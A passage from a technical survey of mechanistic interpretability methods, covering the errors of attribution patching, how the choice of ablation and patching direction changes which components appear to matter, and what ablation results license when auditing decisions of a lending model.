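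The first is saturated attention. A head uses a softmax to turn its matching scores into attention weights, and the softmax is nearly flat where one token gets nearly all the weight. When only one score varies, the weight follows an S-shaped curve. At a score of 8, the weight is 0.9997 and the slope is about 0.0003. If a patch lowers the score to −2, the weight falls by 0.88 to 0.12, but the slope predicts a fall of 0.003. The estimate here is more than 250 times too small because the head's attention was almost entirely on one token before the patch.

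Kramár and colleagues address this problem by recomputing the attention weights that each patch would produce, instead of estimating them, and using the linear estimate only for the steps that follow. Doing this for all the heads takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The second cause is cancellation. A component may push the output up directly and down through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.9, so the true total is +0.1. If the estimate gets the direct effect right but makes the indirect effect 5% too large, the total comes to +0.005, a twentieth of the true value. To reduce such cancellation, Kramár and colleagues compute the scores once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values. A component that scored near zero only because two routes balanced will score high when one of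 them is blocked. This method takes as many backward passes as the network has layers.

The evidence that cancellation caused the misses is slightly mixed. Of the three worst misses among the neurons that the procedure repaired, two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as cancellation would require. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among the indirect routes. Cancellation also depends on the particular prompt, and the repair helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts. An auditor examining one disputed decision can't average over prompts, so the repair is more useful there than in most research.

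With both changes the method is called AtP\*. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than every alternative they tried, and AtP\* improved on it further. Because AtP\* still missed some components, they add a statistical check. They set aside the top-scoring components, 1,024 in their example, and patch random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. A significance test then uses these differences to set an upper bound, with 99% confidence, on the effect of any remaining component.

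This bound is the paper's most useful result for auditing because it covers components that nobody patched individually. But it concerns the effect of each component alone, and the calculation assumes that the effects of components roughly add up. Redundant components break that assumption. In the saturated example, if each subset includes each component with probability $p$, subsets that contain $a$ lower the output only when they also contain $b$, by $p$ on average, and subsets without $a$ never lower it. The check therefore estimates the effect of $a$ as $p$, although its effect when patched alone is 0. Kramár and colleagues treat this as a small bias of the estimator. Someone looking for redundancy might treat it as a sign of redundancy, although a weak one when $p$ is small.

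### A second-order correction

AtP\* repairs particular faults. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, start from the general formula for the error:

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \Phi(\delta).$$

The first term is the curvature of the margin in the direction of the patch. The remainder $\Phi$ is at most $L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$, where $L_3$ bounds how fast the curvature changes along $\delta$. Adding the curvature term to the estimate removes most of the error when $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is small.

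The accuracy of the correction depends on which curvature the formula uses. The curvature of a neuron's activation function at its current input is easy to look up, but Zhang and Wang show that this local value is nearly useless. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting with the local value gave errors above 750%, much worse than no correction. The straight-line estimate fails mainly because of how later components respond to the patch, and these responses also account for the difference between total and direct effects.

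The network-level term can be computed without writing out $H$, which would be enormous. One backward pass gives the slope, and a second pass through that calculation gives the product $H\delta$. For large steps, Zhang and Wang divide the path into $K$ pieces and apply the correction to each, which shrinks the bound on the remaining error in proportion to $1/K^2$. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The rows below show some of the fourteen model-task pairs. "Names" is the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, and "facts" is factual completion.

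| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, 1 step | Corrected, 5 steps | Integrated gradients per head, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too costly |
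| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | too costly |

For Llama, five steps remove 82% of the error on the names task but about 8% on the facts task, where estimates for the most important components are still off by almost half the range. Factual recall is closer to what an auditor of a deployed model would examine. Large steps can also increase the error. In Pythia's row, a single correction overshot and more than doubled it.

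The Gemma-2-2B row is odd because two different methods have almost the same error, about 40%. Integrated gradients along a single head's own path and the multi-step correction should both approach the exact effect as the steps get finer. The similar errors suggest that most of the remaining error does not come from curvature that a few more steps would capture. The curve may have a sharp bend that both methods miss, or the estimated patch may differ in some detail from the measured one. A more accurate numerical method seems unlikely to fix either problem.

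Zhang and Wang turn the curvature term into a warning light as well. Their reliability score divides its size by the size of the estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

The estimate is probably sound when $\tilde R$ is near 0, but the error may be as large as the estimate when $\tilde R$ is near 1. The proposed procedure is to screen all components with attribution patching, flag those with a high $\tilde R$, and correct only the flagged ones. On GPT-2, with a threshold of 0.1, this gave 97% of the benefit of correcting everything with 28% of the computation. For example, one GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its $\tilde R$ was 1.32, so it was flagged, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

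The warning signal catches most of the bad estimates but also flags many good ones. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flags were correct. Zhang and Wang report far better detection after excluding the quarter of components with the smallest steps or the smallest true effects, which matter least to an auditor.

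The score and the correction both need the same curvature term, so scoring every component already includes the computation needed to correct every estimate, unless screening uses a substitute that takes less compute. Correcting one component's estimate takes a forward pass and two backward passes, whereas patching the component takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect. The auditor might as well patch a flagged component instead of correcting its estimate.

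### Correction from a few exact measurements

In October 2026, the same two researchers and Minxing Zheng published *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026). The paper starts from the observation that the estimates for many components on one prompt err in the same direction. Its method splits a fixed budget of exact patches into two parts. The first part is used on a small pilot group, drawn evenly from components with high, middling and low estimates, and the method then shifts every unmeasured estimate by the group's median error. The rest is used to patch the components with the largest estimates.

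They tested this on the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B, using 256 exact patches for the 14,336 neurons in each layer. The average error was 17% to 26% lower, depending on the task, than when they used the same computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates and corrected nothing. The pilot has to be representative, because the average error rose in eight of nine settings when the researchers took the median error from the components with the largest estimates instead.

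The gain is smaller than these figures suggest for someone reading a ranked list. Both approaches already found nearly all of the ten largest effects, since both patched the top of the list exactly. Adding one constant to all the other estimates cannot change their order, at least when they keep their signs. The estimated sizes of the middling and small effects do improve, which helps in judging roughly how much thousands of minor components matter but does little to identify which ones do.

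A second version takes each component's typical error on earlier prompts and uses it to correct the component's average effect on a task over later prompts. On factual completion, it cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% without any exact patches on the new prompts, but on the names task in Qwen2.5-7B it raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this increase to selection bias, because they had measured components mainly on prompts where the components' estimated effects were large. Where the correction does help, it takes about 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up for the initial measurements, so it suits an audit of a lender's whole portfolio better than a review of one disputed refusal.

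### Testing the top of the list as a set

All of these comparisons take the exact effect of each component as the truth. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, ask something closer to the auditor's question, namely whether the top of the list accounts for the behaviour as a set. They keep the highest-scoring edges, give all the others their values from a contrasting input in the same run, and measure how much of the answer's lead survives:

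$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ the full network, $C$ the kept set and $\varnothing$ the network with every edge replaced. A value of 1 means that the kept set behaves like the full network. They repeat this for sets from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and report the average distance from 1 over set sizes, so lower is better. These are some of the published results. ARC is a set of school science questions.

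| Scoring method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Llama-3.1, ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| The same with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

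Integrated gradients over inputs performed best on average in the 2025 paper, which also opened a public leaderboard for later methods. Whole components score poorly partly because the scoring rule counts all of a component's outgoing edges against it.

Surprisingly, exact effects picked worse sets on Qwen-2.5 (second row) than the estimates that approximate them. Exact patching also did worse than a random ranking on a model in the benchmark that the researchers trained to contain a known set of relevant edges. Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it measures each edge alone, which may predict poorly what happens when many edges change together.

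The saturated example shows how the second reason could work. Exact single patches score both components at 0, so a set built from those scores omits both and loses the output. Integrated gradients over inputs moves the whole prompt at once and gives each component a positive score. But this can't be the whole explanation, because plain attribution patching would also score both at 0, and it too beats exact patching on Qwen-2.5. The small sample probably contributed to exact patching's weaker result. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a later competition on the same benchmark, combining several scoring methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked well.

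### How much the scores vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this instability directly. In GPT-2, they computed the exact effect of every edge on each input. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the average effect, but for attribution patching scores it was often larger than the average. If scores followed a bell curve, a standard deviation equal to the average would give about one input in six a score of the opposite sign, meaning that the edge pushes against the answer it supports on average.

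An edge may really matter for one prompt and not for the next, so variation in the exact effects is not an error. It is still another reason not to rely on averages in a single case. The estimates vary more than the exact effects, and this extra variation comes from the method and affects every score for a single case.

To see how this affects the final selection, Méloux and colleagues resampled their datasets a hundred times, selected the important edges each time, and compared the selections using the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number that appear in either selection. The index averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks, which means two selections of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. Rewording the prompts changed the selections less, with an index of 0.80.

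Changing the settings had a larger effect. In one experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to complete a year with a number later than the one in the prompt. The method selected 28 edges with one choice of averaging rule and replacement value, and 10 with another. The index was 0.086, which works out to three shared edges. The difference in size accounts for part of this low score, because the index for sets of 10 and 28 edges can't exceed 0.36. But each selection gave a different answer from the full model on about a fifth of the inputs. Two nearly separate sets of edges therefore did about equally well, as one would expect if the network had several ways to produce the answer. Méloux and colleagues say that the instability is consistent with this reading but doesn't prove it, since noise could also produce some of it.

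They recommend that researchers report how stable a selection is under resampling, and tentatively suggest requiring a Jaccard index of at least 0.8 to call it stable. Auditors could ask developers for the index along with the ranked list, although a stable list can still be wrong about redundancy.

### Exact effects and redundant components

Even if every score equalled the exact effect of patching that component alone, both scores in the saturated example would still be 0, as B's was in the earlier toy network. Yet removing both components together changes the output from 1 to 0.

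Combining the scores does not help. A first-order estimate for a set of components is the sum of the estimates for its members, because each member's change is multiplied by the same slope whether it is patched alone or with the others. For $a$ and $b$ the sum is 0, but the true joint effect is a fall of 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove the corresponding result for a single internal state split into orthogonal parts, showing that the effects of the parts sum to the effect of the whole to first order.

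The second-order expansion has a term for pairs, $\delta_a^{\top}H_{ab}\,\delta_b$, which describes how a change in one component alters the slope for the other. Zhang and Wang omit these terms because rankings of single components do not use them and because the number of calculations needed to measure them all grows with the square of the number of components. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs. Measuring the pair term would not help in the example, because the output is flat in every direction at $a = b = 1$, so this term and the other derivative terms are all 0.

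The dependence appears only when the activations differ from those in the original run. With $a$ already removed, the output is $\min(1, b)$, and ablating $b$ lowers it from 1 to 0. The auditor would have to ablate one component that scored 0 and then test another that also scored 0 to see this, and neither score gives a reason to try it.

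## Ablation and patching as the standard of comparison

A component has no single true effect, although the measured effect of an intervention has so far served as the truth and the attribution score as an estimate of it. To remove a component, an experimenter has to put something in its place, and the effect depends on the replacement and on how the experimenter measures the result.

### What goes in the component's place

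Suppose a head in a lending model writes 6 into the margin for "approve" when the applicant's income is high and 4 when it is low. Half of all applicants have a high income, and the rest of the network contributes −4.5. The model approves a high-income applicant with a margin of 1.5. Whether her approval depended on the head is then a matter of how one removes it:

| What replaces the head's 6 | Margin | Decision |
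|---|---|---|
| Zero | −4.5 | flips |
| The average over all applicants, 5 | 0.5 | stands |
| The value for another high-income applicant, 6 | 1.5 | stands |
| The value for a low-income applicant, 4 | −0.5 | flips |

Zero ablation removes both the 4 that the head outputs for every applicant and the 2 that depend on income. Mean ablation keeps the head's average output and removes only this applicant's deviation from it. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on a randomly drawn input, so the result varies between draws, and here the decision flips in half of them.

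*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes these methods in a common notation and adds a new method. Let $A(x)$ be the component's output on input $x$, $X'$ a random input drawn independently of $x$, and $\pi(x)$ a version of $x$ without the information under study.

| Method | Replacement for $A(x)$ | Counterfactual network |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | The component writes nothing |
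| Mean ablation | $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$ | The component writes its average on every input |
| Resample ablation | $A(X')$ | The component works on a random other input |
| Counterfactual ablation | $A(\pi(x))$ | The component works on a chosen variant of this input |
| Optimal ablation | $a^*$ | The component writes the constant that does the least damage |

Counterfactual ablation is activation patching from a matched prompt. For optimal ablation, the constant is

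$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X,a),\, M(X)\big),$$

where $M(X)$ is the network's ordinary output, $M_A(X,a)$ its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of how far the two disagree. Gradient descent finds the constant.

Li and Janson want $a^*$, the constant that does the least average damage, because a replacement can do harm in two ways. It deletes information about the input $x$, which is the effect an experimenter wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing, so that later components treat the input as a different one or receive contradictory signals. Any replacement chosen without regard to $x$ amounts to a constant or a random mixture of constants, so it cannot do less average damage than $a^*$. Since all such replacements delete all the component's information about $x$, Li and Janson attribute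 any damage beyond the minimum to spoofing.

Judged against optimal ablation, most of the damage done by zero, resample and mean ablation comes from spoofing, in which the replacement value passes misleading information to later layers. Across GPT-2's heads and MLP layers on the names task, optimal ablation of the median component did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Its ranking of components also agreed best with the ranking by counterfactual ablation, with a correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

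An auditor should still check the inputs used to fit the constant. If all of them are refused applications, a constant that produces "deny" may reproduce every decision, and the component would look dispensable because its replacement supplies the answer. The constant also minimises only the average damage, so the damage in one applicant's case could still be large.

### Circuit scores under different ablations

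These choices matter more when the experimenter ablates most of the network at once. Researchers do this to test a circuit, a subset of components and connections they think produces a behaviour, by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the margin remains. A well-known GPT-2 circuit for the names task reportedly preserved 87% of the margin.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with different ablation methods. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating at every token position also gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions specified in the circuit's description. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the score, in one version to a median well over 100%. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero. No two of the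 seven earlier studies they compared had used the same procedure.

The score even changed depending on whether the margins were averaged before or after converting to percentages. Suppose two prompts have ordinary margins of 4 and 0.1, and the circuit alone gives margins of 3 and 0.5. Averaging the margins first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit matched the full model on average but not on many individual prompts, so a good average score is weak evidence for a claim about one decision.

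Miller and colleagues traced one source of disagreement with a tiny transformer that a compiler had built from a known program. At each position, the transformer outputs the share of the preceding characters that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input of the same length. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection looks irrelevant. Zero ablation destroys the information, and the program fails. The connection belongs to the circuit only if finding each token's position counts as part of the task. Miller and colleagues conclude that defining the best circuit for a set of prompts requires specifying the ablation.

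Later work has mostly found the same sensitivity. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used patches from a contrasting prompt to build and test circuits for completing Python documentation in two models. These circuits scored 0.00 under mean ablation, but a circuit for the same task in a third model still scored 0.92. Circuits that still scored well after a change of method generally kept most of the network, which suggests that sensitivity grows with the share of connections ablated.

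*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested circuits by keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component instead of only the selected connections. This more lenient test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

By contrast, the choice of replacement made no difference in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), which studies models that learn "off-by-one" addition from examples, so that 3+3 gives 7. Ablating a group of heads reduced accuracy on the off-by-one answers to 0% and raised accuracy on the ordinary answers to 100% under zero ablation, mean ablation and a third method specific to each prompt. The methods may have agreed because removing some heads leaves more of the network in its usual state than removing everything outside a small circuit.

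### Noising and denoising

Patching can be done in two directions. Noising puts corrupted values into a clean run, and denoising puts clean values into a corrupted run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* shows with two small circuits that the two directions are not symmetric.

Let components A and B each write 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. In an AND circuit, the output is 1 only if both write 1, as when a lender requires both high income and low debts. In an OR circuit, the output is 1 if at least one of them writes 1.

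| Patch | Output of A AND B | Output of A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise A or B alone | falls from 1 to 0 | stays at 1 |
| Noise both | falls from 1 to 0 | falls from 1 to 0 |
| Denoise A or B alone | stays at 0 | rises from 0 to 1 |
| Denoise both | rises from 0 to 1 | rises from 0 to 1 |

Noising one component at a time therefore finds both parts of the AND circuit and neither part of the OR circuit, while denoising does the reverse. In a transformer, an AND arises when a later head depends on an earlier head's output, and an OR arises when two heads do the same job in parallel.

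An auditor who has noised every component and found nothing should therefore try denoising before concluding that nothing matters. Denoising finds redundant components that were active in the clean run, but it misses inactive ones like B in the earlier toy network, which output 0 until A was removed. Denoising restores B's clean value of 0, so the margin stays at −1, where it was with both components removed.

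Testing whether a patch restores a behaviour can also overstate the importance of a late component. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron maps the combination to "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because the neuron's clean value already reflects the head's output. Noising shows that the head is needed too.

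Patching in either direction detects only what differs between the two prompts. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates those that handle the language. In a code-completion example from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), each pair of prompts shares a variable name, so patching between them misses the part of the circuit that copies the name. Similarly, patching between two loan applications from the same postcode reveals nothing about how the model uses postcodes.

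### States the network never enters

Patching combines activations from different real runs, but the combination may never occur in a real run. For example, a head that responds to one applicant's income may feed into layers processing another applicant's debts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied how often such interventions push a network outside its natural range and when this invalidates the conclusion.

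In the simplest case, suppose the network's natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, and an experimenter takes the first coordinate from the state $(r,0)$ and the second from $(0,r)$. The result is $(r,r)$, which is $r\sqrt2$ from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that patching coordinates between enough pairs of states will leave any region other than a box aligned with the axes. They also measured three common methods on trained models, and each produced states that were further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other.

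An intervention can move a hidden state outside its natural range without undermining claims about the output if later layers ignore the directions in which it moved. It becomes a problem when the new state activates a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues build an example with three hidden units, in which the network chooses class A when the units sum to more than zero. To turn each B state into an A state, the experimenter adds the average difference between A states and B states. The last row below is not in their example but follows from their weights.

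| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the patch | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the patch | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two natural A states | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both patches flip the decision, as the experimenter hoped, but the first does so entirely through unit 3, which no natural state activates. Anyone who looked only at the output would take the flip as confirmation that the first patch had imitated the network's ordinary way of recognising an A.

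Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. In the example, this switches unit 3 off and undoes the flip, which they take as proof that the unnatural state caused the flip. The last row weakens this conclusion, because the nearest mixture is the average of the two A states, and the network does not classify that average as an A either. The row also shows a risk of mean ablation, since an average of natural states need not behave like any of them.

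An intervention may also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues add a context signal and a third class, C, to the example. The network then classifies the patched B state as A when the signal is below 0.75 and as C when it is above, although an unpatched network would switch to C only at a higher signal. Testing the patch in one context would not reveal this, and testing it in every context is impossible in practice.

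Grant and colleagues propose a partial remedy for methods that learn which direction in the network's state to swap. They add a training penalty that keeps the swapped states close to natural states with the same properties. On synthetic data, the penalty reduced the distance between the swapped and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, and the interventions still produced the expected output more than 99% of the time. Grant and colleagues caution that smaller deviations can still activate hidden pathways, and they have no general rule for telling harmful deviations from harmless ones.

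Nadaf's software for reward models includes a check based on their paper. It flags patched activations that lie far outside the usual range, then labels them harmless if the effect on the reward is small and pernicious if it is large. The flag is useful, but the size of the effect isn't enough to justify the labels, because a large effect may be genuine and a small one may hide a change that appears in another context.

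### Margin, probability and accuracy

The same intervention can appear to have a large or small effect depending on the measure. If there are two possible answers and a component raises the logit margin of one over the other from −1 to 1, that answer's probability increases from 27% to 73%, a gain of 46 points. If the component instead raises the margin from 4 to 6, the probability increases from 98.2% to 99.8%, a gain of less than 2 points, even though the change in margin is the same.

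Accuracy is coarser still, because it registers only whether the decision flips. Removing a head that cuts the margin from 5 to 0.5 leaves accuracy unchanged, while removing one that moves the margin from 0.1 to −0.1 makes that head appear to account for the whole decision. *How to use and interpret activation patching* therefore recommends the logit difference (the decision margin) for finding components, and allows accuracy for confirming a finished hypothesis. An auditor needs both measures, to see whether removing a component changes this applicant's decision and how close the decision came to flipping.

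The margin can also mislead in denoising. The corrupted run usually gives the rival answer the higher logit, so the margin might start at −3. A patch that only damages the network pushes all the logits closer together, which raises the margin towards zero as if the patch had restored some of the right answer. Looking at the two logits separately shows whether this has happened.

Accuracy also fails to capture some effects of ablation when it is near 0% or 100%. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* reports that the smallest GPT-2 got 0.0% of a set of addition problems right and 99.5% of a set of word-copying problems. Ablation cannot lower the addition score, and the copying score stays the same if the model becomes less confident but its top answer doesn't change. The log-probability of the correct answer, which averaged −7.44 for addition and −0.83 for copying, can still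 change in both cases.

### A faulty ablation in GPT-2

In the same study, Juli Huang found that an ablation can remove the wrong thing without anyone noticing. Huang was auditing existing software that was meant to zero one head at a time with a hook, a small function that changes a network's activations as it runs. The hook acted on the output of the whole attention block, after GPT-2 had already passed the outputs of all twelve heads in the layer through a matrix that mixes them.

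Suppose a block has two heads that output 3 and 1, and its mixing matrix produces their sum and difference, so the block writes (4, 2). Removing the first head should leave (1, −1). The faulty hook instead zeroes the first number after mixing, which leaves (0, 2). This result still contains the first head's output and has lost part of the second's.

Huang ran the faulty hook and a corrected one, which acts before the mixing, on all 144 heads in the copying task. The two sets of effects were essentially uncorrelated ($r = 0.057$), and the five most important heads under one hook were all different from the five under the other. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the correlation was 0.001. The faulty hook produced no error message, and its ranked list of heads looked ordinary.

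This failure is why Huang's first requirement is a correct removal. The other two are an unsaturated continuous measure and matched controls on fresh data. To ensure the removal is correct, Huang's software tests that the hook zeroes the intended head's slice before the mixing, leaves the other slices unchanged and has no lasting effect once removed.

### What matched controls add

Removing any part of a network may do some harm, so a drop in performance means little without a comparison. *Circuit Condensation* reports that, across eight models, cutting the connections of the circuit for the names task left a median accuracy of 0.52, while cutting the same number of random connections left 0.98.

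Huang used half of the copying problems to choose the five most important heads and the other half to test them. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. The average drop for random sets of five heads was 0.029. Four of the chosen heads are in the first two layers, where damage might spread further, so Huang also drew random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones. Their average drop was 0.051, and none of the 1,000 draws in either control reached 0.412.

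The heads clearly matter, but perhaps for more than copying. To measure how much of the damage was specific to copying, Huang subtracted each head's effect on the addition problems from its effect on copying. The chosen heads scored higher than random ones, but chance would produce such a lead about 8% of the time. In a larger repeat with 500 examples, that figure rose to 27%.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran a broader version of this test on five models and six tasks. They compared each task's circuit with a random set of components that had the same number of heads and MLP layers and no overlap with the circuit, and defined

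$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the control set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}.$$

Most of the circuits mattered by this definition, but accuracy fell almost as far when Li and Subramani removed the circuit of a different task instead. The difference was 0.7 percentage points for circuits chosen by integrated gradients and 5.4 points for those chosen by another method. Circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP layers. The conclusions were the same with mean ablation as with zero ablation. A lender's auditor could make the same comparison by removing the components that supposedly drive refusals and checking whether the model can still do other tasks.

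Controls can also reveal that a ranking does worse than chance. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of individual cells. Biologists have read its attention patterns as a map of which genes regulate which. Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory links, then removed heads and measured how well the model predicted which genes respond when an experimenter suppresses another gene. The measure, AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

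| Heads removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |
| Bottom 5 | 0.706 |

None of the drops from removing top-ranked heads was statistically significant, but the drop from removing 20 random heads was. The model is therefore not so redundant that it can lose any 20 heads without effect, which puts the ranking itself in doubt. Kendiukhov also confirmed that the ablations had changed the network's internal states. Removing top-ranked heads disturbed the model's final output 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads, so the null result was not due to an ineffective ablation.

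Kendiukhov concludes that the relevant computation is spread across the whole network, but a simpler explanation may be the layer from which the score was read. The baseline of 0.704 equals the figure that Kendiukhov gives for predictions read from the attention patterns of layer 13, one of the late layers. If the ablation experiments used the same readout, removing anything after that layer could not affect the score. Removing every head in layer 14 left the score at exactly the baseline, as did removing the MLP in layer 15 alone or in layers 13 to 15. The attention patterns that best match known regulation are also concentrated in late layers, while random heads fall mostly in earlier ones. The position of the top-ranked heads would then explain why they seem harmless to remove despite their large effect on the final output. Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the top-ranked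 heads, as Huang did, would test this. The random heads' effect is also small, at 0.007 out of the 0.204 by which the model beats guessing.

### What a null result and a positive result license

A null result from removing a component shows only that this replacement did not change this measure in this run. The cause may be mundane, such as a faulty hook, a measure at its floor or ceiling, a replacement that carries the same information as the original, or a readout upstream of the removal. Running the same procedure on a component already known to matter will expose most of these problems. This check does not help with the OR circuit, where even a flawless removal of A alone gives a null result. A clean null is therefore evidence that the decision did not need the component while the rest of the network was intact, but not that the network made no use of it.

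If replacing a component's value flips the decision, the output depended on the difference between the original value and the replacement. Provided the hook was correct, the component was necessary under that particular intervention. More evidence is needed to call it the mechanism of the decision, because the flip may have come through a pathway that natural inputs never activate, or the model may need the component for every task. The evidence is stronger if the flip recurs under several replacement values and matched controls do not produce it.

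In the lending example, replacing the head's output with zero or the low-income value of 4 reverses the approval, while replacing it with the average of 5 or the high-income value of 6 does not. Reporting only one of these results would mislead. The auditor can instead report that the approval stands as long as the head's output is above 4.5.

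## When a high-scoring component is necessary for a decision

"The decision depended on this head" is a claim about necessity that can be true under some conditions and false under others, and it doesn't specify which conditions it assumes. A more specific claim would be that an approval stands as long as one head writes more than 4.5.

### A definition of necessity

Take an input $x$ on which the network chooses the answer $y$. An experimenter picks a set $S$ of components, a replacement $\tilde a$ for their outputs, and possibly a set $K$ of other components to hold at their original values. Let $m_r$ be the margin of $y$ over a rival answer $r$ when the network runs again on $x$ with these changes. Then $S$ is necessary for the decision if

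$$\min_{r \neq y}\; m_r\big(x;\; S \leftarrow \tilde a,\; K \text{ held}\big) < 0,$$

which means that at least one rival overtakes $y$. In the words of *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), necessity asks what a prediction "cannot survive losing".

The verdict can change with any of the terms. It applies to one input and may not hold for the next applicant. It also depends on the replacement, as the lending head showed, though sometimes only weakly. *Through the Looking Glass* removed the same components by zero, mean and resample ablation, and the shares of predictions that changed were within seven percentage points of each other. The paper's explanation is that a large contribution is lost whichever replacement is used. That explanation works for a component whose output is unusually large on the given input, but mean ablation removes little of the lending head's contribution, because its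 average output of 5 is close to its output of 6 for the applicant.

When a model can give more than two answers, whether a component appears necessary can depend on which rival answer the auditor tracks. Suppose a lending model gives "approve" a logit of 5, "refer to a human" 4 and "deny" 1. Removing a head lowers "approve" to 3.5 and leaves the others unchanged, so the application now goes to a human. An auditor who tracked only the margin over "deny" would have called the head unnecessary, because "approve" still leads "deny" by 2.5.

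Finally, the result depends on what the auditor holds fixed. In the network with components A and B, removing A flips the decision if B stays at 0, but not if B can change in response. An auditor who asks what the model would have done without A normally wants the second version, with $K$ empty, because B would respond in a real network without A.

### Effects that do not flip the decision

A component can affect the margin without being necessary. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) studies how a language model trades points against descriptions of pain and pleasure. To test whether the model's internal state at layer 15 was necessary for its choice between two options, the researchers ablated it at the last token, and the margin fell from 1.25 to 1.125. Overwriting it with an average state left the margin at 1.25. They describe the ablation result as a small but measurable contribution,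 which is a fair description of an effect on the margin. The decision stood in both tests, so neither shows necessity. (Even the effect is doubtful. In bfloat16, a number format common in large models, values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the model used that format the change could be a single rounding step.)

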